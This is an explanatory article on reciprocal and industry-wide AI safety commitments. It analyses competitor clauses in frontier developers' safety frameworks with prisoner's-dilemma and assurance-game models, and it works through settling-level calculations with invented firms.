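# Reciprocal and industry-wide AI safety commitments

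## Why a developer would tie its safety promises to its rivals' conduct

Reciprocal AI safety commitments are promises by AI companies to take certain precautions if their rivals take them too. Industry-wide commitments are texts that rivals sign together. Both are attempts to solve the same problem. Precautions require time and money, and a company that takes them alone may lose ground to one that doesn't.

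Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. Many of them publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which safeguards a model needs if it has particular dangerous capabilities. A typical entry pairs a capability, such as helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, with measures such as filtering the model's answers and protecting its weights (the numbers that training produces, which in effect are the model) from theft. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

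A developer can rewrite its own framework because it is the only party to it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes itself as voluntary. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose amendments, the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company publishes the new text by the day it takes effect. No rival, customer or regulator has a vote. Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Most of the changes were small, but the February 2026 rewrite dropped a promise, still present in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might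 do so if other developers didn't keep similar commitments. Williams and Freund note that California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on these frameworks for their AI laws. However, Anthropic handles legal requirements that go beyond its policy in separate documents, so its voluntary commitments remain voluntary.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the standard account of why a company might want to go back on a safety promise. A company that was certain to be first with a new system would still spend something on safety, because customers, courts and regulators punish failures. When it has rivals, every month of testing is also a month in which one of them may get there first. If one company trims its testing, its expected place in the race improves and everybody else's gets worse, which gives them a reason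 to trim theirs. Askell and colleagues' best guess is that drug companies, which also gain from speed, don't race to the bottom because regulation and liability have made unsafe products expensive. The argument depends on a real advantage to coming first. They concede that AI may not offer one, and that latecomers in other industries have often done better than pioneers.

People inside the companies say the pressure is real. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier developers, says each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. When Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks in late 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.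 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments hadn't seemed to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark PC Gamer quoted in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. None of these people are neutral witnesses, since a company that wants to relax a promise benefits from citing competitive pressure. Anthropic also concedes in its 2026 policy that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones press on, has not yet arisen.

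### Three kinds of promise

This example uses three invented developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, and one safeguard, which is 30 days of testing by outsiders before the release of any model that might help with biological weapons.

A unilateral commitment binds the company that makes it, regardless of what its rivals do. Alder might write, "We will give outside testers 30 days with every such model." If Birch releases a similar model untested, Alder must still give testers the 30 days.

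With a reciprocal commitment, whether the promise binds, or how much it requires, depends on what rivals do. Alder would write, "We will give outside testers 30 days with every such model, as long as Birch and Cedar do the same." Birch's untested release would then free Alder from the promise. Rivals' conduct can also raise the requirement, as it would if Alder had promised testers 30 days or the time its most careful rival allows, whichever is longer.

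A joint pledge is one text that several developers sign, such as "Alder, Birch and Cedar will each give outside testers 30 days." Unless the text includes terms about breaches, Alder remains bound after Birch breaks its word, and the pledge may only be three unilateral commitments in one document.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a survey of research on cooperation among people and machines, points out that separate conditional promises can add up to a collective agreement. Its example is the compact among American states that have each promised their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states promise the same. The condition in a draft commitment is therefore much more informative than the number of signatures.

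### Two games that look alike

Whether a conditional promise is worth anything depends on what a developer would gain by cheating. Suppose Alder and Birch each choose once whether to keep or weaken their safeguards. Weakening means any change in policy or practice that leaves safeguards lower than the company had promised. The numbers below are made-up scores for how well each company does in its own judgment, taking into account money, reputation and fear of disaster. Alder's score comes first.

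The first game is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Birch keeps | Birch weakens |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder keeps** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Alder weakens** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Birch keeps its safeguards, Alder gets 4 by weakening its own and 3 by keeping them. If Birch weakens its safeguards, Alder gets 1 by weakening its own and 0 by keeping them. Alder does better by weakening in both cases, and Birch reasons the same way. Both therefore weaken their safeguards and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping them.

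The second is an assurance game, which many authors call a stag hunt, after hunters who can only bring down a stag if all of them hold their posts. Only one score differs. A developer that weakens alone now gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because big customers leave a company that cut corners while its competitor didn't:

| | Birch keeps | Birch weakens |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder keeps** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
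| **Alder weakens** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Alder now does best by matching Birch. If Birch takes care, Alder gets 3 from taking care and 2 from weakening. If Birch weakens, Alder gets 1 from weakening and 0 from taking care.

Askell and colleagues give a simple inequality that shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the probability Alder assigns to Birch keeping its safeguards. Alder should keep its own if doing so has a higher expected score than weakening them. In the assurance game that means 3*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which holds whenever *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma it means 3*p* > 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* > 3*p* + 1. No value of *p* satisfies that, so Alder does better by weakening its safeguards even if it is certain that Birch will keep its own.

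By the same inequality, a company in the assurance game needs less trust in its rival if being the only careful one hurts less. If that outcome scored 0.5 instead of 0, Alder would need only a one-in-three belief that Birch would be careful too. For this reason, a promise of 30 days' testing is easier to make when trust is low than a promise of a year's.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that maps AI risks onto six standard games from game theory, includes Chicken, in which each player would rather hold firm if it expects the other to give way. Askell and colleagues warn that in games of this type, more trust makes cooperation less likely, because a developer that counts on its rival's caution can skimp on its own.

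### What a conditional promise does in each

In the assurance game, suppose Alder announces that it will keep its safeguards as long as Birch does. Alder would want to do this anyway, so Birch can believe the announcement without a court or fine to enforce it. Making the announcement takes almost no effort and may be enough to raise *p* above one half for both companies. But each company needs to be confident that the other sees the payoffs the same way, and that it would find out if the other lapsed.

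In the prisoner's dilemma, the same announcement would also work if Alder were bound by it. Birch could no longer get 4 by weakening alone, since Alder would follow, leaving Birch to choose between 3 and 1. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* presents this as a solution to the dilemma. An unconditional promise by Alder would not solve it, because Birch would still weaken alone to get 4. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), a paper on getting software agents to bargain, also states that no one-sided unconditional commitment leads to mutual cooperation in this game, while two commitments that are each conditional on the other can make cooperation stable.

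The promise has to be binding, because once Birch is keeping its safeguards, Alder can gain a point by breaking its word, and Birch knows this. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* lists some possible ways to enforce a promise: a reputation that the company would lose, a trusted third party with power to decide, a contract that a court will enforce, or hardware that carries out the terms automatically. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) includes enforcement in a mathematical model of an AI race. In the model, a commitment to act safely stands only if all parties agree to it. A company that commits and then acts unsafely may face punishment, either from the rival that kept its side or from an outside institution such as the EU, while a company that openly refuses to commit goes unpunished.

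With the scores above, any penalty over 1 will remove the temptation for a developer to weaken its safeguards while the other keeps its own. A penalty of 2, for example, lowers that developer's score from 4 to 2, which turns the first table into the second.

A reciprocal promise can still leave both companies with weakened safety commitments. Once both have weakened, neither is in breach, so neither is penalized. Each scores 1, and neither would gain by being the only one to change course. If the penalty applied to every weakening, whatever the rival did, both companies would score −1 in that outcome, and keeping the promise would be the better choice in every case. A developer that makes its promise conditional gives up that extra security, but it may have good reason to. If Alder alone accepts the unconditional version, Alder ends up with 0 and Birch with 4.

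Repeated interaction can partly replace a penalty. Developers release models repeatedly, so a company that weakens its safeguards now may lead its rivals to weaken theirs later. With the first table's scores, Alder gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round if Birch responds by weakening its safeguards permanently, so Alder does better by keeping its safeguards as long as the chance of each further round is above one third. Askell and colleagues note that a repeated prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble a stag hunt for this reason. They also note that very rapid AI progress would make the situation more like a single round, since a developer that expects to pull decisively ahead has little to fear from later retaliation. Safeguards can also be weakened by degrees, which can make it unclear when to retaliate. If a company cuts its testing from 30 days to 25, or keeps the 30 days but sends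 worse testers, its rivals may disagree in good faith about whether they need to respond.

### Deterrence or contagion

People can make two opposite predictions about reciprocal commitments. The first is that reciprocity deters companies from weakening their commitments, because rivals would respond in kind. Birch considers dropping its 30 days of testing but keeps them because Alder and Cedar would drop theirs within weeks, and Birch would lose its advantage. The second is that reciprocity spreads weakening, because one company's lapse releases the others. Birch drops its 30 days anyway, perhaps because it is short of money or never thought the tests were useful, and Alder and Cedar, which would have kept testing under unilateral commitments, are now free to stop.

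Both stories involve the same clause and differ in how often the threat fails. Even a small risk from each rival adds up. If a developer's promise depended on all of 11 rivals, and each had an independent 5% chance of weakening its safety standards in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is about 43%. Askell and colleagues say trust between companies can enter virtuous or vicious cycles, and they see value in some forgiveness so that a misread signal doesn't start a vicious one.

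Alder's threat to follow Birch in weakening deters Birch only if Birch would be worse off once everyone had weakened. Suppose Birch thinks the dangers are overblown and scores general weakening at 3.5, above the 3 it gets from general care. Then the threat gives Birch no reason to hold back, because Birch prefers general weakening. The developer that worries least about safety is therefore the hardest to deter in this way, and it is also the most likely to weaken first.

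The predictions are hard to tell apart because deterrence succeeds when a developer doesn't weaken its safeguards, which leaves hardly any trace. The best direct evidence would be internal papers or staff testimony showing that a developer considered lowering a safeguard but held back because rivals would respond. Without such evidence, one could compare how often developers weaken their safeguards before their rivals do when those rivals' promises are reciprocal and when they are unilateral. Deterrence predicts that this happens less often when the promises are reciprocal.

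Several developers may weaken their safeguards at about the same time without reacting to one another, because a safeguard proved expensive or the political mood changed. They may also copy each other even if their commitments don't mention competitors. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 changes as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and that could happen with or without a reciprocal clause. Evidence that reciprocity caused the damage would be that developers with promises conditional on rivals' conduct followed a lapse sooner or further than developers with unconditional ones, named the rival's lapse as their reason, and cut roughly what the rival had cut. Restoring the safeguard when the rival did would be further evidence. A developer that keeps the lower standard after its rival has returned to the higher one was probably already looking for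 a way out of the promise.

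## Reading the competitor clauses that developers have written

A competitor clause is the part of a company's policy that makes a commitment reciprocal. Suppose Alder writes, "If a competitor releases a dangerous model without proper testing, we may shorten our own tests." Readers can judge how much a clause like this is worth by asking five questions.

1. What triggers it? A rival's release does. If Alder had written "is about to release", a rumour might be enough.
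2. Whose conduct counts? Any competitor's, including that of a tiny company whose model hardly anyone uses.
3. How much proof does Alder need? It hasn't set a standard, so it could act on a guess.
4. Which way do safeguards move? They go down, which makes this a downward clause. An upward clause would oblige Alder to raise its safeguards when a rival's are higher. A downward clause can include a floor, a level below which safeguards may not fall whatever rivals do. Alder's has no floor, so it could cut its 30 days of testing to none.
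5. What does Alder have to disclose? Nothing, so Birch might never learn that Alder had responded to its release. Alder can't deter Birch with a response that Birch doesn't see.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written more than one such clause. Anthropic's 2023 policy had an emergency exception, its October 2024 policy had a broader one, and version 3.4, from July 2026, has an appendix with three scenarios. OpenAI made a promise about rivals in its *Charter* (2018) and a very different one in the April 2025 version of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*. In the table, "highly capable" is Anthropic's term for a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research.

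| Clause | Trigger | Whose conduct | Proof | Direction | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | A safety-conscious project is close to building human-level AI first | That project's | No standard | OpenAI stops competing and helps | None required |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Reckless development makes a global catastrophe imminent | A clearly bad actor's, such as a rogue state's | No standard | Down, no floor | Public explanation where possible |
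| Anthropic, 2024 | A developer reaches a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Any frontier developer's | No standard | Down, no floor | Acknowledgement of the overall risk |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Any frontier developer's | Rigorous confirmation | Down, but staying above the rival | Public announcement and supporting information |
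| Anthropic, 2026: in the lead | Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and no competitor will soon | All competitors' | Clear evidence | Up, with delay if necessary | None in the clause |
| Anthropic, 2026: competitors have strong safety measures | All rivals at or near that level can show that they have contained the risk | All those rivals' | Strong evidence | Up to the rivals' level, with delay if necessary | None in the clause |
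| Anthropic, 2026: general upleveling | A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Any one competitor's | Strong evidence | Up, but delay is optional | None in the clause |

### Permission to do less

Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. Its example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause a global catastrophe, when Anthropic's own AI could help with the defence. A commercial rival that skimped on testing would have fallen far short of this standard. Anthropic would consult governments before acting.

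In October 2024 Anthropic made the exception much broader. It said it might lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protections, and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government for regulation, but it didn't promise to stay any safer than the other developer.

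OpenAI's 2025 clause covers a similar situation but has four conditions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a rival has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

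This is a better clause than Anthropic's of 2024, mainly because OpenAI has to keep its safeguards where they are if it can't establish what a rival has done. But the minimum protection it requires depends on the rival's. If Birch releases a model with no outside testing, Alder could cut its own testing from 30 days to one and still be more protective than Birch. The condition about overall risk might prevent that, but OpenAI makes the assessment itself, and the assessment is easiest to pass after a rival has already made the world more dangerous. A drafter could address this by adding a fixed minimum, such as ten days of testing in all circumstances.

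### Comparing a model with those already available

A company can also make its safeguards depend on rivals without writing a separate competitor clause. It can do this by measuring marginal risk, the danger its model adds to a world where other models already exist.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 reserved its most serious risk category for models that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from the same month, took account of how much a model adds to the tools people already have, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This is reasonable, because a model that repeats what people can find in a library doesn't need the same protections as one that provides new information. But it means that a rival's careless release can move a later model into a lower risk category. Nobody has to invoke or confirm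 anything, or announce that a standard has fallen, so rivals would find it hard to tell that this had happened.

Google DeepMind was more direct in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It described its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. This could make the entire framework reciprocal, with no defined trigger, standard of proof or minimum commitment that applies regardless of what others do.

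Anthropic still allows itself marginal-risk arguments in version 3.4, but it has set procedures for using them in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months to explain how dangerous its models are and why it is going ahead with them. If Anthropic decides that the industry is imposing a high level of risk, and justifies its own work partly by comparison with rivals, it must describe what it knows about their capabilities and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the board, as well as from the chief executive and the safety officer.

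That is a real hurdle, and similar clauses would benefit from one, but it isn't an outside check. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reviewed the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. He reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

### Promises to do more

OpenAI's 2018 charter has the most generous competitor clause. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI decides whether a rival's values and safety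 practices qualify, and the charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. The promise doesn't apply to careless rivals, which most of the later clauses address.

Appendix A of Anthropic's 2026 policy describes three scenarios in which the company has to do more than its ordinary plans require. None of them gives it permission to lower a safeguard.

Two of them can oblige Anthropic to delay its work, but only for highly capable models. A model can meet Anthropic's threshold for these in two ways. The first is to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The second depends on the pace of AI progress, which must be twice what it would be without AI's help in research, and twice the fastest sustained pace from before that help became significant. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling,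 and the trend must look likely to accelerate further. The ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon doesn't by itself meet this threshold.

In the scenario called "Anthropic in the lead", Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This is the nearest thing in the policy to the old promise to pause. The duty applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that it is ahead, but it ends once Anthropic no longer *believes* that it has a significant lead. A drafter could easily require the same proof for both.

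"Competitors have strong safety measures" covers the case where Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or is developing a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall level of protection, as far as it can judge, and delay its work until it can do so.

Because the clause says "every", one careless company can remove the duty to keep up with careful ones. Suppose Alder has adopted this clause, and Birch can make a strong argument for its safety but Cedar can't. It would make little sense for Alder to copy Cedar, but Alder doesn't have to match Birch either, because Cedar's failure means the scenario doesn't apply.

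"General upleveling" doesn't have this problem. If Anthropic has strong evidence that any one competitor has a significantly better safeguard, it must make a significant effort to match it, but only if adopting the safeguard would take no more effort than it took the competitor. This requirement applies even if a third company is careless or the model isn't highly capable. However, Anthropic doesn't have to delay anything while it catches up.

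Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and a careless rival is two months behind. Neither duty to delay applies, because Anthropic can't show that no one else will soon have such a model or that all of its competitors have strong safety measures. The only promise in the appendix that still applies is to try to copy affordable improvements. A commitment to delay would arguably matter most in this situation, which may also be the most likely one, since Amodei describes the leading American companies as often only a few months apart.

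Uncertainty has the same effect. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgment. A lack of evidence keeps the existing safeguards in place under OpenAI's downward clause, but under Anthropic's upward clauses it means the extra duty never begins.

Anthropic has some plans that don't depend on rivals. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, it promises to maintain or improve its current protections. For models that could help well-resourced teams develop new weapons, it plans to extend protections of the same strength to more kinds of use. But it recommends that the industry go further and adopt safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat. This would probably mean security at about the fourth of five levels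 defined by the research organisation RAND. Even if every rival met that higher standard, Appendix A wouldn't require Anthropic to delay such a model unless the model was also highly capable.

### The argument over the February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic adopted this structure when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The rewrite dropped the commitment to pause, which Williams and Freund trace to the policy's first version.

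Anthropic defended the change by arguing that the total risk from AI matters more than the risk from its own models. It said that if it paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It therefore separated what it expects to do regardless of others from what it thinks everyone should do, and said it couldn't commit to doing the second on its own. The worry is reasonable, though a pause by a careful company might not make the world less safe.

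It is less clear that the worry required this rewrite. Anthropic's 2024 policy already let it lower its safeguards if another developer became dangerously careless, but it would have had to point to a particular rival before setting aside its commitment to pause. Anthropic moved this burden of proof before the situation it feared had arisen. Under the new policy, no duty to delay begins until Anthropic shows that its rivals are far behind or that they are all careful.

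Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, was blunter in a list of complaints about Anthropic, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin said that the rewrite abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei answered by listing costly choices that Anthropic had made, such as delaying its Mythos model, filtering biology questions very aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that the cost of these choices was substantial.

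They are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes hold back when it doesn't have to, but they don't replace the commitment that Calvin says it gave up. Birch can't base its own conditional promise on Alder's good character, because it needs to know what Alder will do next time, when Alder may have more to lose by holding back.

Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would bring in embedded evaluators (outsiders with employee-like access who assess the company's safety practices from within) but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. The delay to Anthropic's next model counts against a strict version of that claim. Mathur reports Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay and that the company had acted proactively to meet a higher standard. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described Anthropic's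 recent steps as voluntary and unilateral, and said he hoped to formalise them over time. For now, Anthropic could decline to repeat them.

### Whether the trigger has been met

Appendix A became much less hypothetical on November 10, 2026, when Anthropic said in an amendment to its prospectus that it had determined it had met its automated-research threshold (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had seen from current ones. A day earlier, it had published an assessment of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, saying that it didn't think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

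Both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the pace of research. But they make the appendix hard to apply. The duties to delay depend on whether Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, while half of the definition concerns a trend across several models. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify the future models or when Anthropic expects them.

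Whether a company has a duty to delay could also depend on a difference of a few hundredths in an estimate that outsiders can't fully check. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the company's unpublished figures that it was 1.97. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold hadn't been crossed in July.

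Anthropic can also change the definition. In February 2026, the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. Anthropic revised the test in April and again in July, when it made clear that a constant or slowing rate of progress wouldn't count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI's help. It explained both changes publicly, and the threshold is hard to define. Still, a drafter who wants rivals to rely on a clause should make its trigger at least as hard to amend as the promise.

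In the November filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would publish more. Under its policy, any future Risk Report that covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions must go to an outside reviewer. Appendix A doesn't require the company to announce whether it thinks one of the scenarios applies, or when it thinks one has ended.

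## Working out the level at which reciprocal promises settle

Several competitor clauses together can produce a lower level of safety than any one of them would alone. If Alder lowers its safeguards because Cedar has, Birch may be free to lower its own in response. The effect of a clause therefore depends on which other developers have one, and a drafter can calculate that effect with a short formula.

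### The formula

Suppose we could score every developer's safeguards from 0 to 10. The scale is purely illustrative. Real safeguards differ in kind, and developers would argue about how many points of testing make up for a point of security. A developer with a downward clause then moves to this level:

*next level* = min(*target*, max(*floor*, *summary* + *margin*))

Here "min" picks the lower of the two values in its brackets and "max" picks the higher.

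- The target is the level the developer would keep if it ignored its rivals. It works as a ceiling, so careful rivals don't pull the developer above it.
- The floor is the developer's guaranteed minimum, or 0 if it hasn't promised one.
- The summary boils the rivals' levels down to one number, such as the lowest, the average or the median (the middle one). Clauses rarely name a summary, but they imply one. If any single careless rival can trigger the clause, the summary is the lowest.
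- The margin is how far above the summary the developer promises to stay. OpenAI's 2025 promise to remain more protective than its rival is a positive margin of unstated size. Anthropic's 2024 clause had no margin and no floor.

A set of clauses settles at the levels found by applying the formula to every developer at once, then repeating this with the new levels until nothing changes. This assumes that developers lower their safeguards as far as the clauses allow. Under most downward clauses, a developer "may" lower its safeguards but doesn't have to, so the real outcome could be better.

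### Five developers

This example adds two more invented companies, Dogwood and Elm. Each company starts at its target, which is 8 for Alder, 7 for Birch, 6 for Cedar and Dogwood, and 3 for Elm. Elm has no competitor clause, so it stays at 3 whatever the others do. The table shows where the five end up if the other four all adopt the same clause.

| Clause | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Dogwood | Elm |
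|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting levels) | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Match the lowest rival | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Stay one point above the lowest rival | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Match the rivals' median | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Match the lowest rival, with a floor of 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Match the rivals' average | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the promises allow matching the lowest rival, levels settle in one round. Alder's rivals are at 7, 6, 6 and 3, so Alder may go to 3, and so may the three rivals above that level. If the promises require staying one point above the lowest rival, these four go to 4 and stay there, because Elm, at 3, is still the lowest rival.

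Elm has little effect on the median. The middle two of Alder's rivals are both at 6, so Alder goes to 6, and Birch does too. Cedar's rivals have a median of 6.5, but Cedar's own target keeps it at 6. One drawback of this clause is that Alder and Birch come down even though the companies in the middle of the industry haven't done anything wrong. They would come down just as far if Elm were at 6.

The median also stops working if two of the five developers are careless. If Dogwood were fixed at 3 as well, Alder's rivals would be at 7, 6, 3 and 3, with a median of 4.5, and the three remaining developers would slide to 3 over several rounds. They would stay at 6 if the clause used the higher of the two middle values. A drafter who chooses the median should therefore specify how to calculate it for an even number of rivals.

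Using the average instead of the lowest still lets the other four developers fall towards 3, even though Elm is only one of each developer's four rivals. In the first round, Alder falls to 5.5 and Birch to 5.75, while Cedar and Dogwood stay at 6. From the second round, each developer responds to the others' reductions as well as to Elm, and the four are at about 5.1 on average after two rounds and 3.9 after five.

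*Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2025) proves a general version of this. In the paper's model, players commit in advance to rules for responding to one another, using computer code that nobody can alter afterwards. If one player never contributes and every other player promises to match the average contribution of the others, rounded down, the only outcome consistent with all the promises is that nobody contributes.

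They count this as a strength of the rule. Suppose five players can each contribute 10 units, and each unit takes 1 from its contributor and gives every player 0.5. If they all contribute in full, each ends up with 15. A player who contributes nothing would get 20 if the others still contributed in full, but gets 0 if they match. Someone who foresees this will contribute. The threat of a collapse to zero works in their model because the player who causes it loses 15. Elm's level is fixed, so the same threat can't raise it and only lowers the others' levels.

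If the five developers could only move in whole points and rounded the average up, the first four would instead settle at 6, because an average of 5.25 would count as 6. Gudmundsson and Hougaard object that a player can exploit rounding up by contributing slightly less than the rest without provoking a response. On the ten-point scale the gap can be large, because if all five developers were at 6, one could drop to 3 and the others would stay at 6.

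A floor is much less sensitive to details like these. The four developers with a floor of 5 would stay at 5 even if Elm went to 0 or a second laggard appeared. A floor also combines well with the median. With both, the four would be at 6 while Elm was the only laggard, and those still responding would be at 5 if there were a second. But a floor is an unconditional promise up to that level, so a company that worries about being the only careful one will want it low.

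The order of events can also matter. Suppose the four have matched Elm at 3, and Elm then reforms and goes to 6. Each one's lowest rival is still at 3, so all four have a valid excuse to stay there, even though Elm, which started the decline, has recovered. If the clauses had required a one-point margin, the four would have climbed from 4 to 5 and then to 6, and Alder and Birch would have gone on to 7. Without a margin, a drafter needs some other rule for restoring a level that a developer has lowered.

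### An upward clause alone

An upward clause needs a slightly different formula, since it can raise a developer's level but never lower it:

*next level* = max(*current level*, *summary* + *margin*)

The five developers again start at 8, 7, 6, 6 and 3, with no margin, but now everyone except Elm adopts the clause. If they must match the highest rival, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood rise to 8. If they must match the median, Cedar and Dogwood climb towards 7 and the other two stay where they are. If they must match the lowest rival, nobody moves, because all four are already above Elm. Anthropic's duty to match competitors has a similar weakness, because it applies only when *every* competitor has strong safety measures. Whether a clause uses the highest, median or lowest rival therefore matters in both directions, and the lowest is a poor choice in either.

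Elm stays at 3 in all these cases because it didn't sign. If it had signed the clause that refers to the highest rival, it would be at 8, which is presumably why it wouldn't sign. Cedar might hesitate too, because Alder could raise Cedar's costs by adopting an expensive safeguard. The affordability limit in Anthropic's version reduces that risk.

One developer's lapse can't release another from an upward clause, so the clause can't cause weaker safeguards to spread. It can't deter weakening either, because Dogwood would face no retaliation under its rivals' upward clauses if it abandoned a safeguard.

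Developers could get more influence over each other by making conditional offers. Cedar might offer to go from 6 to 8 if Dogwood does the same. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (2023) recommends this approach for countries' climate pledges. It argues that the Paris Agreement has been ineffective partly because most national pledges are unconditional, which lets large polluters benefit from other countries' efforts. Very few pledges have used conditions, and most of those conditions were too vague to have much effect.

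### How closely people match each other

The worked example assumes that developers match the summary exactly. In economists' experiments on contributions to a common project, most people give a bit less than others do.

In *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (2001), Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr put 44 students at the University of Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. A student could keep each token or put it into a project that paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four. Contributing a token therefore cost the student 0.6 tokens but produced 1.6 for the group. Each student filled in a table with the amount they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. To determine the real-money payoffs, one randomly chosen member's table set that member's contribution, and the other three contributed amounts they had chosen separately.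 The students played only once, so they had no reputation to protect.

Of the 44 students, 22 gave more when the others gave more. Another 13 gave nothing, whatever the others gave. Six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more, and three fitted none of these patterns. Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others exactly. When the conditional cooperators deviated, they usually gave less, and only about 12% of the entries in their tables were higher than the others' average. Fischbacher and colleagues called this conditional cooperation "with a self-serving bias" and suggested that it would make contributions spiral downwards if people played repeatedly.

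Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) tested that suggestion in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* and found that the decline comes mainly from people's wish to give somewhat less than others do. They had 140 students fill in the same kind of table and also play ten rounds, in new groups each round. About 55% were conditional cooperators and 23% were free riders. Contributions started at about 8 tokens and fell by roughly 0.6 tokens per round.

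Fischbacher and Gächter then simulated the game. Contributions stayed at about 8 tokens when players matched what they expected others to give, but fell much as they had in the laboratory when players followed the students' actual tables. They fell about as much when every player followed the average student's rule, which was to give 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 for each token that the others gave on average. Under that rule, contributions settle at about 1.7 tokens out of 20. So contributions can decay without any free riders, though free riders speed up the decay.

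In the formula, this bias is a negative margin. Suppose five developers, none of them Elm, all start at 6. If each tries to match its rivals' average but falls 0.2 points short every round, they will be at 4 after ten rounds and will keep falling until they reach their floors. This can happen without bad faith, since each developer may simply overrate its own safeguards. A drafter can offset the bias by asking for slightly more than equality, or by requiring developers to keep their safeguards unchanged when a comparison is too close to call.

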